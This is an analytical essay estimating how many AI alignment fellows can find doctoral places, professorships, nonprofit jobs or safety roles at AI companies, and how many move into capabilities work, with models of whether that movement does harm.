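The estimate also omits universities outside the United States and Canada, although several fellowships operate in Britain and many fellows could work in Europe or Asia. Computational Complexity (2025), a blog on theoretical computer science, reported in October that universities abroad were trying to attract students and faculty from America, and advised job seekers to consider them. If the rest of the world hired three alignment professors for every one in North America, the total would be about 64 a year. That would make a considerable difference to people who already have a doctorate, but it would still be small compared with the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows forecast for 2026.

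### Doctoral places come first

Most fellows could not yet apply for a professorship, so comparing the number of posts with the number of fellows exaggerates the immediate competition. If other programmes resemble MATS, 135 to 195 of the 900 to 1,300 newcomers who finish a full-time fellowship each year would already have a doctorate. That is 8 to 12 people for each of the 16 posts, not counting people with alignment PhDs who never did a fellowship. Many of these people would also need a postdoc first.

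For most newcomers, the next university position is a doctoral place. Applying MATS's proportions again, I estimate that 585 to 845 newcomers a year, about 65% of the total, have finished a bachelor's degree but not a doctorate. Some are already doctoral students and do not need a new place. If fellows took all 160 alignment places, there would be enough for between a fifth and a quarter of this group. Fellows will not get them all, because computing departments receive about 15 applications for every student who enrols, though each person usually applies to several departments. If fellows took half the places, 80 a year would start a doctorate, or between 6% and 9% of all newcomers.

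Doctoral places in alignment can increase faster than professorships. American computing departments have between three and four doctoral students for each tenured or tenure-track professor. At that ratio, 16 new alignment professors would eventually supervise about 55 students and take on eight or nine new ones a year, so nearly all of the 160 places depend on existing professors. If an established machine learning professor takes up alignment, that professor's next student can work on it without the department hiring anyone. Judging by Chen and colleagues' figures, professors do change subject in this way when a field is growing.

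Such a change adds students much faster than it adds permanent jobs. In 2025 the responding departments took on about ten new doctoral students for every assistant professor they hired. If alignment follows the same pattern, each year's 160 new students will compete for about 16 professorships when they finish, and people moving from other universities may take a third of those.

The association expects the recent fall in doctoral intake to reduce the number of graduates seeking academic jobs in the early 2030s, so students who start now should face fewer rivals from other parts of computing. If intake stays 12.8% lower and hiring returns to its 2025 level, each graduate's chance of a professorship will rise by about 15%. If hiring instead stays a third below that level, as the 2026 advertisements suggest it might, the chance will fall by almost a quarter, even with fewer graduates.

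## University alignment groups and the doctoral and postdoctoral awards that feed them

Fellows can join a university without waiting for it to create a professorship. Fellows without a doctorate can start one if a department admits them, a professor has time to supervise them and somebody funds them. Those who have one can bring outside funding for a postdoc. A professor with a grant can also hire fellows as engineers or research scientists while the grant lasts. Each route depends on an existing professor, and none leads automatically to a permanent job.

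### Berkeley and Montreal

The best-documented university alignment group is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. It opened in August 2016 with a $5.6 million grant from the Open Philanthropy Project, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. The foundation has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* page lists ten professors, 20 doctoral students, seven research fellows (most of them postdocs) and six other researchers. Parts of it are out of date; it still lists Johannes Treutlein, the MATS alumnus who moved to Anthropic, as a student. The ten professors belong to ordinary departments of computer science, engineering or psychology at Berkeley, Cornell, Michigan and Princeton, and several work mainly on other subjects, such as robotics or healthcare. The professors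 would presumably keep their jobs if the center's grants ended, but many of the postdocs and other staff would not.

The 20 listed students started between 2019 and 2025, one to five each year, with an average of just under three. Actual intake was somewhat higher, because the list omits students who started in those years and have already graduated. Even so, three places a year is less than 1% of the 360 fellows MATS could train annually. At least three of the 20 had been CHAI interns before starting their doctorates, so an internship in a professor's group can lead to a doctoral place.

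Of 15 former doctoral students, three are professors, seven work at companies and five work at nonprofits. That 20% is higher than the 12 to 13% that Roy and colleagues calculated for computer science, but all three professors began their doctorates in 2012 or 2013, before CHAI opened. None of the other 12 has a faculty post, although some finished as recently as 2024 and may still get one. At least seven of the 12 still work on AI safety.

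CHAI's former postdocs and research fellows have done better in the academic job market. Two of the three on the list are assistant professors, at Oregon State and the University of Southern California, and the third is at Google DeepMind. Staff jobs have led to academia less often. Two research engineers left in 2021 after three years, one to join Google and the other to take a master's degree.

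Most university groups are much smaller than CHAI. David Krueger, who moved from Cambridge to the University of Montreal in 2024, works on alignment at Mila, an AI institute there. Mila lists a doctoral student and a collaborating researcher under his current students. Schmidt Sciences' *David Krueger* shows that its programme on trustworthy AI supports him. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligent AI. He is on leave for 2026 and is not accepting new students, so more grant money would not let his group admit anyone while he is away.

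### Awards that students and postdocs bring with them

An outside award lets a professor take on a student without finding the money. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, gives its doctoral fellows tuition and fees for five years, $40,000 a year to live on and a $10,000 research fund. FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists 15 fellows, with eight in the class of 2022, three in 2023, two in 2024 and two in 2025. Six of the 15 are at Berkeley.

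This small intake has stopped for now. The Future of Life Institute took no applications for any of its awards in autumn 2026, and its *Fellowships* gives no date for reopening them.

It is too early to judge what most award holders will do, since five-year awards from 2022 run until 2027. Treutlein, who received one that year, went to Anthropic. Zhijing Jin, another 2022 recipient, is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, where she runs the Jinesis AI Lab. An outcome like Jin's adds the most to universities' capacity to absorb researchers, because she can now supervise others, but it required the university to provide a post as well as FLI to pay for her training.

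FLI discourages holders of its awards from joining the leading AI companies, even to work on safety. They must agree to give half their gross pay to charity if they take a job at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI within two years of finishing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that an average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. A graduate who gave away half of that salary would still have two and a half times the stipend before tax, so the pledge reduces the financial incentive to take these jobs but doesn't remove it.

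FLI's postdoctoral award, also paused, pays $80,000 a year, less than MATS pays on its extensions. But it lasts much longer: three years, subject to annual renewal, according to Research Connect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships*. Applicants need a mentor, typically a professor, who commits in writing to support them, according to Harvard University's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety*. A fellow whose only mentor works at an AI company would therefore usually have to find another.

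The Cooperative AI Foundation supports doctoral students who study cooperation problems involving AI systems. It received 177 applications in its first round, according to its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. A year later it chose 14 people from 240 applications, or about 6% (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*). The first round offered up to $40,000 a year plus tuition for the rest of the doctorate. For 2026, Effective Altruism's *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)* lists the same annual maximum for living costs, but for no more than three years.

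With FLI's awards paused, those 14 awards would cover about 2% of the 585 to 845 newcomers a year who might need a doctoral place after a full-time fellowship. Most alignment students must get their funding from ordinary university sources or their supervisors' grants.

An award doesn't always create a new doctoral place. Both schemes accept people who have already started a doctorate, and for them the award may change the research topic without adding a student. New applicants still need a professor with time to supervise them, and if no professor has time, the award only affects who gets an existing place.

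### How much of the money buys lasting posts

None of these personal awards pays for a job that continues after the award ends. FLI's 15 doctoral awards will cost $3 million in living stipends alone if every holder completes five years. That sum would cover the median nine-month salary of an American assistant professor of computing for about 23 years, excluding benefits and pay rises. One professor with a normal group would probably train fewer than 15 students in that time, so FLI is getting more researchers for its money. However, the awards add a supervisor only if a university hires one of the holders.

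Larger sums reach universities as research grants. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 and has since announced its first 60 grants and new money that brings total support to £27 million. If all of it went to those 60 grants, they would average £450,000, enough to employ a few researchers for a few years. Between January 2024 and Transformer's report on the field, Coefficient Giving, which also funds Transformer, put more than $205 million into work on "navigating transformative AI". That total covers nonprofits and individual researchers as well as universities.

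None of the money from the doctoral and postdoctoral awards pays for lasting university posts. Probably almost none of the research grant money does either, because those grants normally fund a project for a fixed period. A grant can still have lasting effects where permanent posts already exist. CHAI is still running ten years after its founding grant, in part because its professors could stay at their universities and raise more money.

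### Should fellows want a doctorate?

Adam Gleave, who did his doctorate at CHAI and then founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that many people in AI safety undervalue doctorates. He recommends them to people who want to become research leads, meaning researchers who can develop their own agenda and eventually supervise others working on it. He thinks most other jobs in the field need different preparation, and that someone who wants to be a strong engineer, for instance, will learn faster on a good engineering team.

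Gleave recommends a doctorate mainly for the feedback it provides. A beginner may need six months to find out that an idea doesn't work, while an experienced mentor can often see the problem straight away. By proposing ideas every week, a student gradually learns to predict what good researchers will think of them. A doctorate also provides several years of funding and considerable freedom, enough to try two or more ambitious agendas. Independent researchers have freedom but usually no mentor, while research engineers have colleagues but spend most of their time on other people's ideas.

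Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week. MATS provides an hour a week, but only for about 12 weeks, or about 12 hours in total. A fellow who continued weekly meetings through a 12-month extension would reach 64 hours, while a five-year doctorate at Gleave's minimum would provide 130.

But many doctoral students don't get good mentoring. One reader with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience replied that most advisers are too stressed to spend much time training students, and estimated that students spend less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programmes. Another reader objected that many doctorates teach bad methods and a deliberately obscure writing style. Gleave agrees with much of this criticism and tells applicants to question a professor's current students before accepting a place. But he thinks even a mediocre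 adviser's students learn to include baselines, repeat experiments and report uncertainty, practices he often finds missing from safety research by people without such training.

Two of CHAI's 15 former students lead safety nonprofits, which fits Gleave's view. This is weak evidence, because Berkeley admits very strong applicants who might have become leaders anyway.

In one of three objections about the future, a critic offered to bet that AI companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities. Current numbers suggest the opposite if alignment includes everything that conference papers class as safety. With 160 students starting each year and staying for five years, North American universities would have about 800 in training. Olson counted about 373 safety staff at four leading AI companies, including people who were fully trained when they arrived. Leaving out interpretability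 cuts the university figure to about 550. Counting only control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk cuts it to about ten, and on that definition the critic is very likely right.

Companies also depend on universities for some of their researchers. Four of CHAI's 15 former students work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. But a doctorate is not essential for these jobs. One person joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, and had regular advice from a manager and time to pursue research ideas.

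A second objection was that professors willing to supervise alignment students are leaving for industry. Computing departments overall lose few professors this way, but alignment has far fewer specialists to lose, and not all who leave go to companies. Krueger is on leave to work at a nonprofit. Owain Evans, formerly a full-time alignment researcher at Oxford, now runs a research group in Berkeley and mentors MATS fellows, so he still trains people, but not as a university supervisor. The objection is a good reason for applicants to check whether a supervisor plans to stay, and to prefer a department with more than one alignment supervisor.

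The third objection is that a doctorate takes too long. Gleave assumes that it takes about five years to become a research lead, and says this looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within that time. He thinks someone who expects it in ten years would still have five years to do useful work. One reader pointed out that someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years must also allow for the possibility that it arrives next year. Another answered that research need not be useful in every scenario, and that a doctorate might be worthwhile if it made later work three times as good.

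A simple model combines these arguments. Suppose the chance that it becomes too late for alignment research to matter is the same every year, and that a doctoral student produces nothing useful before graduating. Then the training is worth the delay if it improves later work by more than this factor:

break-even improvement = 2^(years of training / median years remaining)

If the median time remaining is ten years, five years of training is worthwhile only if it makes later work at least 1.4 times as valuable. The required multiple rises to two if the median is five years, and to almost six if it is two years. A five-year doctorate that triples the value of someone's work is worth doing if the median time remaining is above about 3.2 years. That threshold rises to 4.2 years if the doctorate takes 6.6 years, the American median.

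These thresholds fall if students do useful alignment research during the doctorate, as many do. If that research is half as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, and the median timeline is 3.2 years, a five-year doctorate only has to double the value of their later work to be worthwhile. AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has made short timelines more plausible, which weakens the case for a doctorate that starts with years of unrelated work. The case is still fairly good for a fellow who can begin alignment research immediately under a capable supervisor.

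### Papers, references and access to models

Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has no shortage of students. Fellows are therefore less likely to meet a department that dislikes their subject, but they face more competition, and their evidence of ability may not be the kind departments want.

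Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong, a web forum, or on the more selective AI Alignment Forum. They get detailed comments quickly, whereas even the fastest conferences take about three months, according to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. In 2023 Krueger reported that safety researchers outside universities said they avoided academic venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy.

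An admissions committee may find such work hard to judge. Some academics also doubt its quality. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the field's usual venues. This problem is easier to fix than a missing degree, because machine learning researchers now post papers online before peer review, and a fellow can likewise share results quickly and still submit them to a conference.

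References are a related problem. A professor can compare an applicant with previous doctoral students in terms other professors understand. A fellowship mentor at a start-up may know the applicant's work just as well but be unknown to the department. Gleave notes that a research assistant job in an academic laboratory is better suited to doctoral applications, because the professor can write a strong letter and the projects are usually publishable. Fellows who want a doctorate have good reason to choose a mentor with a university post, or at least to write a paper with someone who has one.

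Access to the most advanced models is harder to arrange. Krueger says many researchers feel they must join a company to work on them, and that university work seems less relevant without access. The disadvantage is smaller than many people assume, since some company employees told Transformer they had little more access than academics. The Cooperative AI Foundation offers award holders early access to new models where it can.

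Students also need publications, which can lead them to choose problems they can finish quickly. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023) predicted that universities' share of safety research would grow. A commenter replied that the main AI venues favour papers that demonstrate a working method or explain a known phenomenon, so academics would concentrate on present-day systems. The commenter doubted that a student could publish enough on aligning a fully autonomous agent with everyone's interests to fill a dissertation.

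Later publication counts fit both predictions. Safety's share of conference papers more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, though some of the authors work at companies. Very few of the papers were about control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Researchers outside universities may publish more of their work on those subjects outside conferences, so conference counts probably understate how much there is.

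A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be allowed to publish. A university alignment group can publish unflattering results, provided its students can get access to the models they need.

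## AI companies: hiring for safety and movement into capabilities work

The companies that build the most advanced AI models can offer fellows access to those models and a lasting job that doesn't require a doctorate. University alignment groups often can't offer either. But the companies employ far more people to work on capabilities than on safety, and some of the fellows they hire end up working on capabilities.

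### Safety staff at the largest companies

The most recent count of safety staff at AI companies is a rough one that Olson published in March 2026. Olson counted about 373 people, or about 3% of the staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI.

McAleese's 2025 census found only 105 people at the same companies, not counting xAI. Growth explains little of the difference. At the field's usual rate of 25% a year, 105 people would become about 130 a year later, and xAI is unlikely to employ the other 240. Olson and McAleese probably define safety work differently. Olson's "safety-oriented roles" could include people who stop customers misusing a product, whereas McAleese mainly looked for researchers. Someone who wants to do alignment research will therefore find fewer suitable jobs than Olson's figure suggests.

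Some teams are growing much faster than the field. In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year. Kidd thinks management limits this growth more than money does. Managers at OpenAI supervise 10 to 20 people each, and one manager on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18.

If a team of one manager and 18 researchers triples to 57 people in a year, it needs two more managers, even if each new manager also takes on 18 people. If managers could properly guide only six people each, the team would need about eight managers in total. Companies therefore prefer recruits who could soon lead others, and turn away people who would make competent junior researchers.

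Internal budgets can also stop a team from growing. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from across the field. At some of the larger organisations, teams had time to supervise more people but could not hire them because management had not allotted the posts.

### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's own alignment fellowship shows how a company can train researchers and then hire them. Anthropic announced it as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would work full-time with its researchers for six months from March 2025. The pilot was mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research. Fellows were not employees, and Anthropic wanted each to finish with a paper as first or joint first author.

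The programme now lasts four months, and Anthropic reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic researchers pitch projects, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with a mentor. Applicants don't need a doctorate, previous machine learning experience or publications, but Kidd recalled an acceptance rate of about 2%.

Anthropic's fellowship pays well for a training programme. University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* lists a stipend of $3,850 a week in the United States, plus benefits and about $15,000 a month for computing power. The stipend comes to about $65,000 over 17 weeks, almost as much as the median computing postdoc earns in nine months. Its annual rate is roughly $200,000, more than the about $171,000 that a new assistant professor of computing earns with summer funding. Including computing power, each fellow costs Anthropic about $125,000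 for the 17 weeks, before benefits and mentors' time.

More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined Anthropic full-time to work on AI safety. That would be about 70 people if all 200 fellows had finished, or about 53 if a quarter were still in the programme. The first cohort began about 18 months ago, so Anthropic has hired about 35 to 47 former fellows a year, while American and Canadian computing departments probably hire about 16 alignment professors a year. But 35 to 47 jobs are enough for only 3% to 5% of the 900 to 1,300 newcomers who finish a full-time fellowship each year.

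Other fellowships should not expect to place 35% of their fellows at a single company, as Anthropic's did, because Anthropic chooses its fellows from a large pool and watches them work for four months before deciding whom to hire. In the MATS interviews, employers' best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them, or a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted. Some interviewees thought even three months was too short to tell whether someone could do research independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them test four or five times as many people. Anthropic's programme is partly a long job interview, and the company might have hired some of the same people without it.

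The programme also now covers more than safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks for AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Engineers who work on systems and performance usually try to make models faster or cheaper to train and run. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can make it safer, more capable or both. Some Anthropic fellows may therefore do capabilities work from the start. Other fellowships that list Anthropic's programme as an alumni destination would need to check each person's track before counting the move as a step into safety research.

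Anthropic's hiring also helps narrow the estimate of how many safety posts the four companies add each year. If their safety staff grew by 25% a year, the companies would add about 93 posts, and Anthropic's former fellows would fill 38% to 50% of them. That share seems too high for one programme at one company, so safety staff are probably growing faster. If the staff doubled in a year, the companies would add about 370 posts. A reasonable range is therefore 100 to 370 posts a year.

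### Who puts safety methods into products

Many of those posts will not be open to fellows. The MATS interviews distinguish between researchers, who test whether a safety method works, and engineers, who build it into a product. The engineers have to make the model safer without making it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right.

Researchers might find a way to make a model refuse to help with chemical weapons. The engineer who adds this to the company's next model has to check that the model still answers school chemistry questions and writes working code. Other teams may be changing the same model at the same time, and their changes could undo the safeguard.

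Nobody can learn to do this work outside a company that builds such models. It also requires senior software engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to develop. Companies therefore fill these jobs largely with their own engineers, who already know the internal systems and standards. Fellows have a better chance of a research job, particularly if they have scarce expertise, such as in testing language models, or are strongly committed to the company's safety mission.

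Even Anthropic's fellowship gives limited preparation for product work. According to the University of Chicago page, fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces rather than the company's internal systems. Some of the people MATS interviewed suggested that fellowships should let participants practise on large shared codebases. This would teach them to navigate a complicated system, though they would still have to learn each employer's codebase.

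A company that moves an engineer from a product team to a safety team increases its safety headcount without creating an opening for a fellow. If companies filled half of their 100 to 370 new safety posts a year this way, 50 to 185 would be left for outside applicants, including experienced researchers who have never done a fellowship. Safety researchers can also move to the teams that make models more capable, where knowing how the company trains its models is useful.

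### How many fellows move into capabilities work

The lowest estimate comes from MATS's 2024 alumni survey, in which 1.4% of respondents (one of 72) were "working/interning on AI capabilities". However, the same report describes the jobs of three alumni who chose this category. One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and usually largest stage of training a model. Another described their work as "alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", and the third was working on start-ups intended to improve AI safety.

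According to a correction to the report, the mismatch arose because two of the three people replied in September 2024, after MATS had compiled its statistics. Including them gives three people out of 74, or 4.1%. Excluding the person working on safety start-ups would lower the share to 2.7%.

The percentage is very uncertain because it is based on one case among 72 respondents. Even in a random sample of that size, one case would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 7.5%. The respondents were not a random sample, and alumni who had moved into capabilities work may have been less willing to reply.

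Clay's analysis of 647 profiles from nine fellowships found that 4.5%, or about 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies, the ones building the most advanced models, but were not explicitly on safety teams. That figure would include a lawyer or policy adviser who does no capabilities work. It would exclude an engineer who improves models at a smaller company, and anyone on a safety team whose job is partly to make models more capable.

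Clay's sample also included 213 people from programmes in governance, policy and journalism, who are less likely to have the skills to train models. If all 30 people at frontier companies came from the other programmes, they would make up about 7% of the people sampled from those programmes.

The highest estimate comes from a comment on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. The commenter says that long-term career data on MATS alumni show eight people in safety roles for every one in capabilities. The commenter refers to "our alumni", so presumably works for MATS, and may well be Kidd, since the comment revises an argument he made earlier. The commenter does not give the data's sample size or date, or define a capabilities role.

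MATS reported in August 2026 that 75% of alumni work in safety. At a ratio of eight safety roles to one capabilities role, about 9% of alumni would work in capabilities. That estimate falls to about 6% if the safety roles include only jobs at organisations, which about 47% of alumni hold.

| Estimate | People counted | What counts as moving | Who classified the job | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
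| MATS survey, published statistics | 72 alumni from 2021–23 | Working or interning on capabilities | The alumni | 1.4% |
| Same survey, with two late replies | 74 alumni from 2021–23 | Same | The alumni | 4.1% |
| Clay's profiles | 647 alumni and current fellows of nine programmes | Job at a frontier company, not explicitly on a safety team | Clay, with AI tools | 4.5% |
| MATS career data, from the comment | MATS alumni, number not given | Capabilities role, not defined | Apparently MATS | About 6–9% |

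Differences in timing could explain much of the spread. Clay's sample includes some fellows who are still in a programme and have had no chance to move. Data that follow alumni for years include more of their moves. If 2.5% of the fellows still outside capabilities work moved into it each year, almost 10% would have done so after four years. AI companies have also grown since MATS ran its survey in 2024, so recent fellows may be more likely to get an offer from one.

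The result also depends on who classifies the job. The alumnus working on safety start-ups chose the capabilities category, but an outsider would probably have chosen safety. An outsider might also have chosen safety for someone who worked on both alignment and pretraining.

The most plausible estimate is that 5% to 10% of technical fellows have moved into capabilities work a few years after their programme. If that share applies to each year's 900 to 1,300 newcomers, between 45 and 130 of them will eventually make this move. That is at most about 1% of the four companies' current workforce, although many of those employees are not researchers.

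### Whether the movement does harm

Critics have long worried that programmes meant to reduce AI risks also supply people who increase them. In 2023 Kidd, responding for MATS, called the concern real and important. The stakes have grown since then. The team at Coefficient Giving that funds MATS and similar programmes gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

Kidd's main defence is that safety is more neglected than capabilities, so one more researcher adds more to safety. A commenter on the Coefficient Giving essay illustrates this with invented numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme added 500 people to each group, the first group would grow by 5% and the second by 50%. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers would fall from 10:1 to 7:1.

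The ratio matters if dangerous AI arrives once capabilities researchers have done a fixed amount of work. Let C be the number of capabilities researchers, S the number of safety researchers and K the years of capabilities work needed. Dangerous AI then arrives after K/C years, and the safety work done by that time is

safety work = S × K / C

If K is 100,000 researcher-years, the original workforce reaches dangerous AI in ten years, and safety researchers do 10,000 researcher-years of work in that time. After the programme adds its 1,000 people, dangerous AI arrives about six months sooner, but safety researchers do roughly 14,300 researcher-years of work before then, 43% more than without the programme.

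On these assumptions, a programme leaves the ratio unchanged if it adds one safety researcher for every ten capabilities researchers. The commenter from MATS thinks the true break-even point is probably closer to one for every hundred. If MATS places eight people in safety for each one in capabilities, its ratio is far above both figures.

But this only shows that the programme as a whole does more good than harm. If the same programme had added 500 safety researchers and no capabilities researchers, they and their colleagues would have done 15,000 researcher-years of work before dangerous AI arrived. The movement into capabilities therefore reduces the total by about 700 researcher-years, or 5%. A funder who could prevent it cheaply would still have good reason to do so.

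A more serious objection is that safety research itself speeds up capabilities. Kidd accepts this and told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work". The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make models follow human intentions, but it also made chatbots much more useful and helped start the commercial boom that followed ChatGPT.

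Kidd is undecided whether that technique sped up AI unnecessarily. Other researchers would probably have developed it before long, and more capable models later made new kinds of safety research possible, including most of the work on control. Even so, job titles can understate the effect. A survey would class the inventors of such a technique as safety researchers, though they may have done more for capabilities than hundreds of people on pretraining teams.

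Safety research can also help a company release a stronger model. One of Anthropic's fellows developed a method that needs only a few examples to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). It became a key part of the protections Anthropic uses for models that could give dangerous help. The method reduces the risk of misuse, but it presumably also helps the company justify releasing those models.

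The model can allow for such side effects. Suppose each safety researcher also advances capabilities half as much as a capabilities researcher does. Without the programme, dangerous AI would arrive in about 9.5 years, after about 9,500 researcher-years of safety work. If the programme added 500 safety researchers and 500 capabilities researchers, it would arrive in 8.9 years, after about 13,300 researcher-years of safety work. The extra safety researchers would still help a great deal, although governments would have less time to pass laws.

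This result depends on the new researchers working on the problem that makes advanced AI dangerous. Another commenter on the essay distinguishes methods that keep today's models well behaved from methods that would still work on far more capable ones. Research on today's models might never lead to methods that work on later ones, but still let companies deploy stronger systems sooner. If all 500 new safety researchers did work of this kind, the relevant safety work done in time would fall from about 9,500 researcher-years to 8,900.

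Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether research on present models will apply to more powerful ones. People who expect it to should want many more safety researchers, even at AI companies, while those who don't should worry about a large part of the companies' safety work, including work by fellows who never leave a safety team.

The numbers of people moving are also a poor measure of rare events with very large effects. One commenter argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of earlier efforts to interest people in existential risk. The commenter thought that if the founding of those companies counts as a harm, those efforts were probably strongly harmful overall. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts harms so broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including a community that worked on these risks for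 years and that people now consult about them. Habryka thought it plausible, but not obvious, that the harm was greater.

The essay's author thinks that without this movement the world would face the same risks almost as soon, and less prepared. The author also argues that AI now attracts so much money and talent from elsewhere that today's programmes can do little to speed it up. This second argument is convincing for the 45 to 130 fellows a year who might join existing capabilities teams. It is less convincing for founders, because one new company could have a larger effect than all those fellows combined, and MATS deliberately encourages alumni to found companies.

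Habryka judges programmes partly by where they send people. On this view, the worst programmes mostly place people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, and the best place them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening. By this standard, a university post would usually be better than a job at an AI company, even one on its safety team.

### Would more university posts reduce it?

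None of the estimates shows why people moved. Some may have wanted a university post and failed to get one. Others may have chosen a company for its pay, computing power or access to its models, and would have done so however many posts universities offered.

Pay better explains why researchers leave universities than why they change teams inside a company. Kidd said that frontier companies pay safety staff as much as other staff. If so, a safety researcher at one of these companies would earn little more by moving to a capabilities team. People who make that move probably do so because they prefer the work or because the company needs them there more.

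Comparing people who narrowly won a university place with those who narrowly missed one would be more informative than asking people why they left. Most fellows have no doctorate, so the comparison should start with applicants for doctoral places in alignment. Suppose 12% of those who narrowly missed a place and 4% of those who narrowly got one work on capabilities eight years later. Missing out on a place would then account for about eight percentage points of the movement into capabilities work. If both groups moved at the same rate, extra doctoral places would probably not keep people out of that work.

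The study would have to last that long because doctoral students can hardly join a company full-time while studying. After three years, a doctoral place might seem to have prevented moves into companies when it had only delayed them. Researchers would also need to record whether unsuccessful applicants found a place at another university, which would reduce the difference between the groups.

Advertised university posts in computer science fell by about a third for 2026, which offers another possible test of whether a lack of professorships pushes people into capabilities work. If it does, a larger share of fellows with doctorates should move into that work, with less change among fellows who could not have applied for a professorship. Companies might also have become keener to hire PhDs that year, so researchers would need to compare the results with those from countries or subjects where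 university hiring did not fall.

Data on job offers would help show whether researchers join companies because universities have too few posts or because they prefer the work. A researcher who turned down an alignment professorship to train models at a company did not move for lack of a university post. The Taulbee Survey counts refused offers, but it doesn't show where those candidates went or how many worked on alignment.

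A shortage might also have its largest effect on people who never become fellows. Kidd writes that the best option for many rejected applicants is a doctorate in computer science or a job at an ordinary technology company, where they can build their skills. MATS turned down about 2,080 people for summer 2026 alone. If 5% of them went into capabilities work, that would be about 104 people, within the range estimated for all newcomers who complete a fellowship in a year. The three estimates exclude these applicants unless they later got into one of the programmes.

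At present, a shortage of professorships probably explains little of the movement among fellows, because few of them have the required doctorate. A shortage of doctoral places could matter more. Departments and fellowships could test this with the applicant lists they already have, but they would have to follow the people they rejected as well as those they accepted.

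## Nonprofit research groups and the shortage of supervisors

Nonprofit research groups can offer fellows lasting alignment jobs without requiring a doctorate, and they do not build more capable models. But most of these groups are small, and their managers say they have too few people to supervise newcomers. The fullest account of this shortage comes from 23 interviews MATS conducted in late 2025.

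John Teichman of MATS conducted all the interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. MATS picked the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, aiming to cover AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most interviews were about technical safety, so the findings on governance jobs are based on only a few.

### Why groups want people who need little guidance

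Interviewees told Teichman that a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the guidance gets worse, even when the group has money to hire more. The group then has no time to help a hire who struggles, so it looks for people who can choose a research question and work on it with little help. They usually have years of experience. Juniors get that experience mainly by working under a supervisor, so the shortage of supervisors also slows the training of new supervisors.

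Employers found it hardest to teach "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities without constant advice. It is also hard to judge from outside. Academic references helped little because, according to one remark in the report, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some employers wanted fellowship mentors to fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence.

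Teichman describes the study as a synthesis of impressions and does not report how many interviewees held each view. MATS has an interest in the results, since it trains juniors and ends the report by inviting donations. The main finding is more believable because it is somewhat awkward for a programme that supplies juniors. But almost any employer would prefer staff who need no training, and interviews cannot easily distinguish that preference from a real shortage of supervisors.

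BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports much the same thing. Hiring managers at groups with fewer than 50 staff wanted people who could lead work independently and would accept less than a large technology company pays. This is weak confirmation, because BlueDot also provides training, recommends its own course at the end of the article, and may have spoken to some of the same organisations.

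Better support comes from Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), who examined in *How much technical talent is there?* whether consulting firms could do technical safety work. They identified 403 firms that offered machine learning services and estimated from LinkedIn profiles that about 1,100 of the firms' 3.3 million employees were capable machine learning researchers, with an 80% interval from about 250 to 3,200. They also ran a three-day trial in which eight companies each had to program a method for making a model forget selected data. Five earned at least a conditional recommendation.

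Even the capable companies preferred to have an outsider, such as a senior alignment researcher, set the direction and take responsibility for it. A group with money could therefore buy much skilled programming but would still need its own senior people to decide what to program.

### How posts stay empty while hundreds apply

A separate set of interviews in 2026 covered seven organisation leaders and recruiters and 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety. One organisation had received 670 applications for one special-projects post. Yet posts stayed open for months, and one candidate went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

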